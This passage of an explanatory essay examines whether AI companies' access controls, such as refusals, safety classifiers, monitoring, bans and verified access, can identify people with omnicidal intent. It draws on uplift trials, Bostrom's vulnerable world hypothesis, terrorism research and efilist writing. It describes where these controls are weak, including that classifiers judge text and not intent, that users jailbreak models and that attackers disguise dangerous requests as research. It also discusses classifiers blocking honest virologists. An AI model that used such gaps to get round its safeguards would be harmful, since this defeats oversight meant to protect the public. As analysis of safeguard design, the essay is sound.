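# People who want everyone dead, and whether AI access controls can find them

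## The question and the terms

Omnicidal intent is the wish to kill all or nearly all human beings. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) similarly defines an omnicidal event as one that kills all or almost all humans. Very few people have left evidence of omnicidal intent. They include some people who acted alone and members of apocalyptic groups, usually exemplified by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

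The question now has practical importance for companies that sell access to AI models. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. If even a handful of people among a billion want everyone dead, a company would like to turn them away and serve everybody else, but it has mostly text to judge them by. A student revising for an exam, a novelist writing about a plague and a man in despair can all type something that a killer might type.

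### Opinion, fantasy, intent and capable intent

Some people believe that the end of humanity would be a good thing. Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, is the view that all sentient life is harmful and should end. Negative utilitarianism holds that the only aim of morality is to reduce suffering. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) recounts an objection that the philosopher R. N. Smart raised in 1958: the theory seems to require destroying humanity, since nobody would then be left to suffer. Someone can accept that argument without acting on it, or reject the theory because of it, as Smart did. Antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, is milder still. Humanity would die out if everyone followed it, but following it does not require killing anyone.

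Fantasy differs from opinion. A 2025 YouGov survey of 1,600 Americans, described in Asia Times, asked people whether they fantasised about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group could start again. In that scenario a disaster causes the deaths and some people survive, so a "yes" is weak evidence that the respondent would hurt anyone. Violent fantasies are also common. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, cite research in which as many as 91% of college students reported homicidal thoughts, and only a small minority of people ever act on them.

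A person with omnicidal intent wants to kill everyone or help do it. Nobody can observe what a person wants directly, so professional threat assessors look at conduct. Police Chief Magazine's *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent* describes a path from grievance through ideation, research and planning, preparation and breach to attack. It advises looking for behaviour that belongs to one of these stages, such as enquiries about a victim's routine or the sudden purchase of a gun. This advice suits an attacker with a particular target, but someone who wants everyone dead doesn't need to learn a victim's routine, and much of their research would look like ordinary reading.

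Capable intent is the same wish in a person who could carry it out. Estimates of how likely an attack is are based on both the adversary's intent and capability, according to the IADC Lexicon, an online glossary of security terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also separates motive from ability and argues that one person seldom has both. He worries that an AI model could supply the missing ability, which would move people from the group with intent into the group with capable intent.

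McCauley and Moskalenko put political opinion and political action in two separate pyramids, rather than treating opinion as a step towards violence, because ninety-nine per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them, while many others join in violence for revenge, status or love without having the ideas at all. They base that figure on jihadist politics in the United States and Britain, where they compare perhaps hundreds of people who act with tens of thousands who hold radical opinions. No comparable count seems to exist for people who favour extinction, and the ratio could be quite different. The distinction between opinion and action probably still applies to them, so an efilist essay is weak evidence of intent, and a person may have the intent without any philosophy. Public statements are also an incomplete record of who wants everyone dead. In a comment on the LessWrong forum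 about a list of people who had voiced omnicidal urges, Simon Knutsson pointed out that it left out anyone who wanted to kill everybody and had kept quiet about it.

Writers on the subject mix these groups up. *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a forum post, gives the Islamic State and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as its two examples of existing agents who are willing to end the world but lack the technology. But the movement asks people to stop having children, and the Islamic State kills people in order to rule those who remain.

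### Terrorists, states and mass shooters

Torres makes that last point about terrorists in general. Most of them have nationalist, separatist or other political goals that require a living population. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone. Torres argues that states have a similar reason for restraint. North Korea's leaders, for example, would find it harder to control territory during the famine that could follow an all-out nuclear war. This argument covers only what such actors would do on purpose, not accidents or a war that runs out of control.

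State weapons programmes still matter to AI companies. Anthropic worries about speeding them up, and cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. But a government with laboratories and trained staff differs from a lone misanthrope, and a filter that hinders one may do little to hinder the other.

People who want destruction on a huge scale have different aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a chapter on what it calls agential risks, lists four possible goals: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. It treats goals as largely independent of motives. An apocalyptic believer and a radical ecologist might both want extinction, while Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as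 the Unabomber, wanted civilisation to collapse but, in Torres's account, did not want humanity to die out. Of the four goals, only human extinction is plainly omnicidal, though killing a large part of the population also counts if "large" means nearly everyone.

Suicidal mass shooters are harder to distinguish from people who want everyone dead. Their plans don't require survivors, so the argument about the Irish Republican Army doesn't apply to them, and Torres lists school shooters among the people who could endanger humanity if they had the means. But McCauley and Moskalenko describe school attackers as typically lonely and depressed people with a grievance, and a grievance is usually against a particular school, workplace or group of people who wronged the attacker. Wanting to kill those people and as many bystanders as possible falls short of wanting everyone dead. Nobody knows how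 many shooters would have gone further with a better weapon.

### Dual use and uplift

None of these distinctions is visible in a technical question. Knowledge is dual use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A locksmithing course, for example, teaches skills that can let a family back into their house or help a burglar rob it. Biology has many such cases. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company adds that sophisticated people with bad purposes know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The most capable people a company wants to stop may therefore send the requests that look most respectable.

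Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other resources available to them. It varies between people, just as satellite navigation helps a visitor to a strange city far more than it helps an experienced local taxi driver. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing groups, as in a trial that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, a test group could use a version of Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The uplift is the test group's score divided by the control group's, so a figure of 2 would mean that people with the model scored twice as high. A high score for a plan does not show that someone could produce a working weapon, and Anthropic concedes that it is hard to infer from such scores how much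 the model would help a real attacker over months of work.

### What a company can do with a request

A company has eight main controls. They differ most in how much of the user each one takes in.

| Control | What it sees | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The conversation so far | The model declines, or leaves out the dangerous part |
| Safety classifier | A request and its answer, as they pass | A block or a fallback |
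| Fallback | Only the request that the classifier flagged | A less capable model answers |
| Later monitoring | Stored conversations, sometimes many from one account | A flag for human reviewers |
| Human review | The flagged text, its surroundings and the account's history | Dismissal, closer investigation or a penalty |
| Ban | An account, and others belonging to the same user | Loss of the service |
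| Police referral | The whole case that reviewers have put together | A report to law enforcement |
| Verified access | Identity, institution and stated purpose | Looser filters for that user |

Models learn to refuse requests through training. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but still to discuss violence as history, news or fiction without operational detail. Amodei accepts that people can "jailbreak" any model, or get it to produce what its makers trained it to withhold, and for that reason he presents the safety classifier as a second safeguard.

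A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers while the main model works. Anthropic writes a "constitution" for its biology classifier, a set of rules about which content is allowed and which is restricted, and trains the classifier on examples that follow those rules. According to Amodei, such systems account for close to 5% of the total cost of serving some models. A classifier learns a boundary between topics, so a graduate student and a poisoner who send the same sentence after the same conversation get the same result.

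Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless person or request that the system flags, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it misses. Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic deliberately blocks some material that is very likely benign, to leave a safety margin around the material it considers dangerous. Because nearly all users are harmless, a classifier with even a low false positive rate can flag many harmless people.

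Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside the restricted category. Professional virology is inside that category, so when the filter stops an honest virologist, it has worked as designed and Anthropic counts no error. But the block is a false positive for the virologist and for anyone asking whether the system can recognise dangerous people.

When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology. This fallback makes either kind of mistake less harmful to the user, who gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

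The controls described so far act within seconds, but later monitoring has time to look for patterns across messages. OpenAI explains that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying beside others from the same person. This method should suit the biological case, since Anthropic expects that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Yet Anthropic says in the same report that it has given its after-the-fact monitoring for chemical and biological misuse a lower priority because the results gave it too little to act on. OpenAI relies on the method much more, though for violence of every kind, and uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to pick out accounts for trained staff to review.

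OpenAI uses these reviewers because, it says, automated systems may detect a signal of concern without fully capturing the intent behind it. Reviewers can dismiss a case, escalate it for deeper investigation or find a violation. When OpenAI bans a user, it closes the account, tries to find the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it keeps the criteria flexible because users may never spell out a target, a means and a time. The requirement that harm be imminent is a poor fit for a project that would take months. OpenAI makes these referrals at its own discretion. When a government asks for a user's data, OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires either valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death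 or serious injury.

Verified access starts with the person. Anthropic vets some customers by hand and lifts the classifier for those with a legitimate need. Since November 2025, it has granted these exemptions in large organisations to named individuals instead of the whole firm. This vetting can expose an impostor who claims to work in a laboratory, but it reveals much less about what a real employee with real credentials wants if that person has never told anyone.

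## Why a few people might matter, and the case for doubt

The main reason for AI companies to look for people who want everyone dead is that such people might be able to do more harm than an ordinary murderer. The argument that they could has two premises, that a few people among billions want mass death and that technology keeps lowering the skill needed for mass killing. If both are true and nothing else changes, more of those few will become able to act, and eventually one of them will succeed.

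Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or grey (inventions with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that atomic bombs had been easy to make from ordinary materials. In that world, physicists could not have kept the secret for long, governments could not have confiscated the materials from every home, and nihilists, extortionists and curious people would have destroyed one city after another.

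Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and would ignore any threat of punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He reasons that human characters and circumstances vary so much that some fraction of people will choose almost any action, however self-defeating. The figure doesn't come from a survey or a count of attacks.

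The residual includes more than people who want everyone dead. It also includes extortionists, who need someone left alive to pay them, and people who want revenge for a particular injustice. Bostrom also sets the threshold for disaster below extinction. He counts civilisation as devastated if an event is at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. His argument could therefore be right about devastation even if it is wrong about extinction.

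Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to cause mass destruction make devastation extremely likely, as long as states can't reliably stop individuals before they act. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to qualify, and vice versa. If five people of modest skill needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape. If the same effort produced a weapon that killed billions, he would expect civilisation to end within a few years, because one willing team would be enough. He cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons, as evidence that such teams exist. He leaves open whether there is any technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel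 confident that there isn't.

### Who would press the button?

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, narrows the group by asking who would press a doomsday button if every citizen of Earth had one. To cause extinction on purpose, a person would have to accept their own death and want everyone else's too. Even suicide bombers usually don't want this, because they die for a group they hope will survive. Torres sorts dangerous agents by motive into superintelligent AI and four human types, with real examples of the human ones.

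| Type of agent | Torres's example | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Idiosyncratic actor | The Columbine school attackers, 1999 | An attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing |
| Idiosyncratic actor | Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, 2004 | Revenge on his town, whose buildings he wrecked with an armoured bulldozer |
| Ecoterrorist | James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel, 2010 | An end to human births |
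| Religious terrorist | Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | A final war that its own members would survive |
| Rogue state | North Korea | Territory and the survival of the state |

Lee and Aum Shinrikyo come closest to omnicidal intent. Torres thinks that the Columbine attackers would have pressed a button that would kill everyone, and that Lee probably would have, but these are guesses about dead people and a device that doesn't exist. Some sects have sought their own deaths, such as Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in 1997, and others have sought the deaths of nearly everyone else. Torres found no notable group that sought both. This is limited reassurance, because a sect that expects a chosen few to live still wants almost everybody dead.

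Motive is also a poor guide to what a person would do. Heemeyer and the Columbine attackers are classed as the same type and all had a grievance, yet some residents said that Heemeyer went out of his way not to injure anyone, while the Columbine attackers planted bombs that could have killed hundreds. The four goals in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* help separate people who share a motive. Torres's suggestion that idiosyncratic actors are probably the most numerous type is the most awkward one for anyone trying to spot such people, because these actors have no shared ideology to look for and often no group to infiltrate.

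### The chance of at least one attempt

A short formula shows how a tiny share of dangerous people can add up to a large risk. Let n be the number of people who could carry out an attack, and p the chance that any one of them tries in a given year. Each person then has a 1 − p chance of not trying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody tries is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one attempt is:

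1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1,000 capable people and p = 0.001, the chance of at least one attempt in a given year is about 63%. The average is one attempt a year, but the chance is below 100% because some years would have two or three attempts and others none. If p is 0.000001 instead, the chance is about 0.1% a year, or 1% over a decade.

Bostrom's one in a million is a share of the population, not a yearly rate, but the same calculation applies. The chance of finding at least one member of the residual is 0.1% among 1,000 capable people picked at random, 63% among a million, and close to certain among ten million. The premise about technology matters so much because the number of people able to cause mass death can grow even if the share who want it stays the same.

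If only one attempt in a hundred works, the 63% chance of an attempt becomes about a 1% chance of a successful one. Torres has applied the same arithmetic to accidents. If 500 people had access to a doomsday button, and each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, disaster within the decade would be about 99% likely. The formula suits accidents fairly well because one person's mistake has little to do with another's.

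The formula assumes that people act independently, which is one of its two weak points when applied to deliberate attacks. Suppose all 1,000 capable people belong to a single organisation whose members act together or not at all, and the organisation has a 0.001 chance of acting this year. Each member's chance of taking part is still 0.001, but the chance of an attack drops from 63% to 0.1%. Once somebody has acted, however, imitation makes further attacks more likely. Bostrom expects that one such attack would make the idea familiar everywhere and lead more people to consider it.

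The other weak point is p, which nobody has measured. The two values above differ by a factor of a thousand, enough to change an attack from more likely than not to a remote possibility. Capable people also aren't a random sample of humanity. Many have trained for years among teachers and colleagues, and nobody knows whether that filters out people who hate mankind. The historical record helps only a little. According to Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone. A great many people must have had basic laboratory skills for decades, and none of them has devastated civilisation. That may be because almost nobody wants to, or because basic skills are nowhere near enough.

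The formula also implies that stopping some of these people reduces the risk less when there are many of them. When an attempt is unlikely, turning away half of the would-be attackers halves the risk. When they would make ten attempts a year on average, turning away half still leaves a 99% chance of at least one that year. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He doesn't know whether one attacker or thousands would have to use a new weapon before civilisation fell, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number of attackers required lies between the old total and the new one. If the possibilities span five powers of ten, the chance of that is about 6%.

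Bostrom allows an exception that matters for AI companies. At first, only a small, identifiable group, such as the staff of a certain kind of laboratory, may be able to use a dangerous technology, and screening them more closely could then make a real difference for a few years. For a technology that anybody could use, he turns to preventive policing and describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He estimates this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the objections because, in his view, most readers already know them.

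### The case for doubt

In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman say it is almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. But they think it extremely unlikely, at least in the near to medium term, that terrorists will cause existential harm, by which they mean human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. A shorter version of their argument, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, adds that this may not stay true forever.

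They describe three ways terrorists could do it: attack humanity directly, sabotage an effort to avert some other catastrophe, or cause so much disruption by ordinary terrorism that governments neglect a larger danger. Sabotage might take only modest ability, but it depends on coincidence, since wrecking a mission to deflect an asteroid matters only if an asteroid is heading for Earth. A direct attack depends less on luck but needs far more ability than a typical terrorist organisation has, or even one backed by a state. AI help would matter most for a direct attack, where organisation, secrecy, scale and skill are all obstacles.

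Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that a group would have a much better chance of killing everyone than one person would. In most cases, every member would have to want human extinction. People join violent groups out of love, family loyalty or a desire for excitement, but few would help end the world for those reasons. That leaves groups with a shared ideology, and few ideologies would support extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman name three: the belief that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and the strong form of negative utilitarianism, which they had not seen any violent group adopt.

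An AI model could weaken this barrier because it can do some of a colleague's work without sharing the user's motive, though how much is unclear. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. Supplying such a hint takes experience that a beginner lacks, so a model may still add more to a competent team than to a lone amateur, though the evidence is only 20 tasks from one company.

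**Secrecy.** Kallenborn and Ackerman say little about secrecy, but a plot that needs a group is harder to hide because every recruit might talk. They want intelligence agencies to watch for groups with apocalyptic aims, and they concede that watching believers who have done nothing violent raises hard questions about freedom of religion and speech. Somebody who consults an AI model instead of a colleague has one fewer person who might talk, but if a company hosts the model, the conversation passes through its systems and reviewers may read it. Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a September 2026 article in Japanese. The company knew about those requests because users had typed them, but the requests don't establish what the users intended.

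Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. Kallenborn and Ackerman don't think terrorists could plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons to threaten the species. They worry more about disease because it spreads by itself, but natural limits and human countermeasures would make it hard for a disease to kill everyone. They think traditional methods are unlikely to produce a disease that could overcome these obstacles, even with considerable effort, but newer biotechnology might. They report that experts disagree about this. Some point to persistent technical obstacles, while others think such threats are almost certain to emerge.

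An AI model would therefore have to help with original research that trained scientists have failed at or never wanted to try. Teaching a beginner an established procedure would not be enough. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several tests that come closer to measuring this ability. One measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI says it runs this test because scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. Another measures how well a model predicts whether experiments will support particular hypotheses, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. OpenAI calls both exploratory. They measure parts of a scientist's work, and a model that scored well on either would still be far from able to help someone make a weapon that could kill everyone.

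### Can beginners do the laboratory work?

Researchers have more direct evidence about skill than about any other barrier. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt, without instruction, five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

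Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but reached it among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, whether or not they finished.

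Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI slightly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Participants with AI access found it less useful in the last week than in the second, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

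The trial is weaker evidence against uplift than its main result suggests, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because the organisers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did separate tasks without having to combine them into a whole project. On the other hand, a determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks and would have newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

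Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. One explanation is that a model can supply knowledge but not manual skill. Another is that the models in the laboratory trial gave poor advice.

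Bad advice explains a good part of it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task began with a choice that participants could work out at a computer. The original trial counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them completed the task, so poor lab technique looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

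That 41% is an upper estimate of how easy the manual part was, since people who found the right approach may also have been better at lab work. More importantly, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. They think a new trial could find greater uplift, but this prediction is based on transcripts, and testing it would require running the trial.

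Jia and colleagues, also from SecureBio, argue that people usually use the term "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how gained only by practice, for skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, but diagnosing a failure that no written guide describes takes years of experience. They conclude that laboratory inexperience does little to prevent the simpler kinds of misuse, while the need for expert judgement remains a real barrier. If they are right, the novice trials are better evidence about attacks on the scale that terrorists have already attempted than about extinction, because an attempt to kill everyone would run into problems that no guide covers.

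### What companies concluded about later models

AI companies can't wait for a perfect trial before deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it needs stronger safeguards. Hong and colleagues tested older models, and only on beginners, so their result is compatible with Anthropic's judgement that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help a weapon developer. An attacker with some training might gain more than a beginner from the same model, because they could tell good advice from bad.

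OpenAI's tests also now go beyond question-and-answer. Turner describes one in which an outside group, Sequitur Research, evaluated how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. If software and robots took over more of the manual work, the finding that beginners struggle at the bench would matter less. But simulated work leaves out the spills and contaminated samples that defeat real beginners, and a lone attacker would still need access to real equipment. Scientists disagree about how worried to be, and MIT Technology Review reports that many consider existing safeguards sufficient.

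Better help with laboratory work raises n in the formula. If AI models made 1.4 times as many people capable, the yearly chance in the earlier example would rise from 0.1% to 0.14%, and if they made 4.16 times as many capable, it would rise to about 0.4%. Such ratios mislead when the starting number is close to zero. Probably nobody today could make a weapon that kills everyone, and a model that enabled the first ten people to do so would matter far more than any multiple measured on student volunteers. Even then, the risk would depend on whether any of the ten wanted to use the weapon, which trials of laboratory skill can't measure.

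## What people say: efilist writing and opinion surveys

The evidence on motive comes largely from what people say, because trials of laboratory skill can't measure what people want. Some have written that extinction would be good, and many thousands have answered survey questions about destruction. Efilist writing comes closest to a public case for killing everyone. It grew out of a milder academic argument about having children.

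### From antinatalism to promortalism

The South African philosopher David Benatar is the best-known defender of antinatalism. In his main argument, he compares a person who exists with one who never does, and claims that pain and pleasure don't balance.

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

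Benatar counts avoiding pain as an advantage of never existing, but he doesn't count missing pleasure as a loss, because there is nobody to be deprived. He concludes that existing has disadvantages compared with never existing, and no advantages. According to *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism*, he defends this asymmetry between pain and pleasure by arguing that it explains other moral judgements, such as the belief that we have a strong duty not to create someone who will suffer but no matching duty to create someone who will be happy. He argues separately that most lives are quite bad, and that people rate their own too highly because of well-known psychological quirks.

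Many philosophers reject the bottom right cell of the table. Those who want as much happiness as possible in the universe think missing happiness is a loss even if nobody is deprived of it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" (recounted in Torres 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*).

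Benatar's comparison doesn't cover people who already exist. He requires a much stronger reason for ending a life than for not starting one. *From Abstinence to Assistance* illustrates the difference with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Not implanting an embryo that will develop the disease is far easier to justify than claiming that a person who has it shouldn't go on living. Torres reports that Benatar therefore accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and rejects a "killing-extinction".

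Promortalism, the view that dying is better than continuing to live, drops that higher bar. Jiwoon Hwang, a promortalist writer, extended Benatar's asymmetry to the dead, arguing that if missing pleasure isn't bad for someone who never existed, it isn't bad for someone who no longer exists. The obvious objection, which Benatar has made in debate, is that a living person has an interest in staying alive and someone who never existed does not. *Why Death Is Most in One's Self‐Interest, and Necessarily So* defends a related view it calls thanatism. Its argument depends on three principles about what can be good or bad for the dead, so anyone who rejects one of them can reject the conclusion.

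Both are arguments about a person's own death. Hwang wrote that promortalism did not make it "obligatory or even permissible to kill other people without their consent". The quotation comes from *Efilism*, an unreviewed draft by the Wikipedia user Zero Contradictions. The draft is a weak source, but it quotes Hwang directly.

Writers on the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, disagree about what promortalism means. Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025) describes it as opposed to harming others. Baumgartner's *Killing for Nothing* (2025) defines it as the belief that sentient beings should die sooner rather than later, voluntarily or not. Hwang's statement supports the narrower definition. But the bomber, Guy Bartkus, called himself a promortalist and used the word interchangeably with efilism, so the label a person chooses doesn't reliably show whether they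 would hurt others.

### Efilism and the step to killing

Gary Mosher, a self-taught philosopher from New Jersey, largely created efilism. He posts on YouTube as Inmendham and has published more than 4,000 videos but has only about 14,500 subscribers, according to *¿EFILismo o abiolismo?* (Huertas García, 2026), a Spanish article that itself defends the annihilation of all life. A Reddit forum on efilism had more than 10,000 members before Reddit closed it in May 2025. Both audiences include critics and curious people, and nobody knows how many of them are efilists.

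Huertas García traces efilism to three premises: the universe has no designer and was harmless until DNA produced creatures that could suffer; nobody consents to being born; and the human brain never stops wanting things, so dissatisfaction is people's natural state. Bartkus went further and held that pleasure is only relief from suffering. Mosher concludes that humans, as the only species intelligent enough, have a responsibility to arrange a "graceful exit" for life on Earth.

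To favour killing everyone, an antinatalist must also believe that the deaths of people now alive would be less bad than the suffering they prevented, and that one person may make this decision for everyone else. Hwang thought death was better for everybody but still refused to let anyone decide for somebody else.

The premise about consent ought to stop efilists at the same point. If it is wrong to impose life on people who haven't agreed to it, it seems just as wrong to impose death on people who haven't agreed to that. Efilists answer this objection by adding up suffering across all creatures and all future time. They argue that a vast number of animals not yet born will suffer without their consent, and that this suffering outweighs the rights of people alive today. Because they don't let a right against being killed limit this reasoning, they move from "life should not begin" to "life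 should be ended". Efilists discuss a "red button" that would end all life, and Zero Contradictions reports that they would press it even if it caused tremendous pain, because they expect more pain if life continues. Benatar told an interviewer he would not press it.

Even this reasoning gives little support to an attack that kills only humans. If people died out and other animals survived, the animals would go on suffering, and the only species capable of Mosher's exit would be gone. Huertas García makes the first of these points. Torres adds that most people who favour extinction think a catastrophe gets worse with every death and becomes an improvement only if nobody is left. An attack that killed half of humanity would be a disaster by their standards, so a careful believer would have strong reasons not to risk one. But violent people may not reason this carefully. Bartkus's bomb could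 not have brought extinction any closer, and according to Pozzoli, he wanted to draw attention to efilism.

Efilism also fits poorly into the FBI's category of nihilistic violent extremism, which covers violence driven by hatred of society and a wish for its collapse. The FBI said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". But Baumgartner, drawing on the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, points out that a nihilist denies any objective morality, while an efilist claims a moral duty to end suffering. Much efilist prose is about compassion for animals, so a screen for hateful text could easily miss it.

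### What adherents say about violence

Mosher has contradicted himself on violence. On his website, he calls "destroying all life" the wrong way to look at efilism, asks readers for compassion and sober judgement, and tells them they may live out their own lives. Huertas García could not establish whether Mosher added this after the bombing. In a video that the Long Beach Post reviewed, Mosher said that to make something go extinct, "you have to kill the generation". He also said that the end would require "some unpleasant activity", but that he wasn't recommending violence as a first option, partly because he couldn't carry it out himself.

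The day after the bombing, Mosher posted a video complaining that Bartkus had put the whole subject in jeopardy. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) reports that he denounced the attack and said that lonely, despondent people with little investment in their own existence are dangerous. He told the Long Beach Post that "all causes have bad advocates" and that he did not encourage or incite violence. Brian Levin, who founded a centre for the study of extremism in California, dismissed Mosher's attempts to distance himself, but was more worried that the publicity would bring efilism to unstable young people who might kill themselves. If he is right, someone who discusses efilist ideas with an AI model is more likely to be a danger to themselves than to humanity.

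Amanda Sukenick, a Chicago filmmaker who campaigns for efilism, wants to keep horrific philosophical conclusions firmly separate from what anyone should do in practice. According to Zero Contradictions, she has also said that she had to talk people out of killing strangers at random. If her account is accurate, some people in her circle had voiced violent intent, and another efilist dissuaded them.

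Antinatalists had been warning about efilism for years. In 2021, some of them published an open letter collecting violent statements by Mosher and other efilists, and The Independent reports that people in childfree and antinatalist forums had drawn attention to the danger before the bombing. Reddit closed the efilism forum four days after the attack. The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing* says Reddit did so because the forum broke its rules on self-harm, while Zero Contradictions says the reason was incitement to violence.

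The share of people with these views who reject violence depends on the group. Torres, who has written a history of the subject, says that almost none of the authors who have argued for extinction in print has advocated murdering everyone. Many of them explicitly rule out any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short. Pozzoli says that not all efilists see themselves as violent, but that several of the best-known have justified violence, played it down or called for it, often against pregnant women. The forum had rules against violent speech, though its moderators may have adopted them partly to satisfy Reddit. Zero Contradictions states that most efilists would support violence that reduced suffering overall, but relies partly on the open letter, which drew on a deliberate search for violent quotations. Nobody appears to have surveyed efilists, and even a "yes" to pressing the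 red button would be an answer about an imaginary device.

### The world destruction argument

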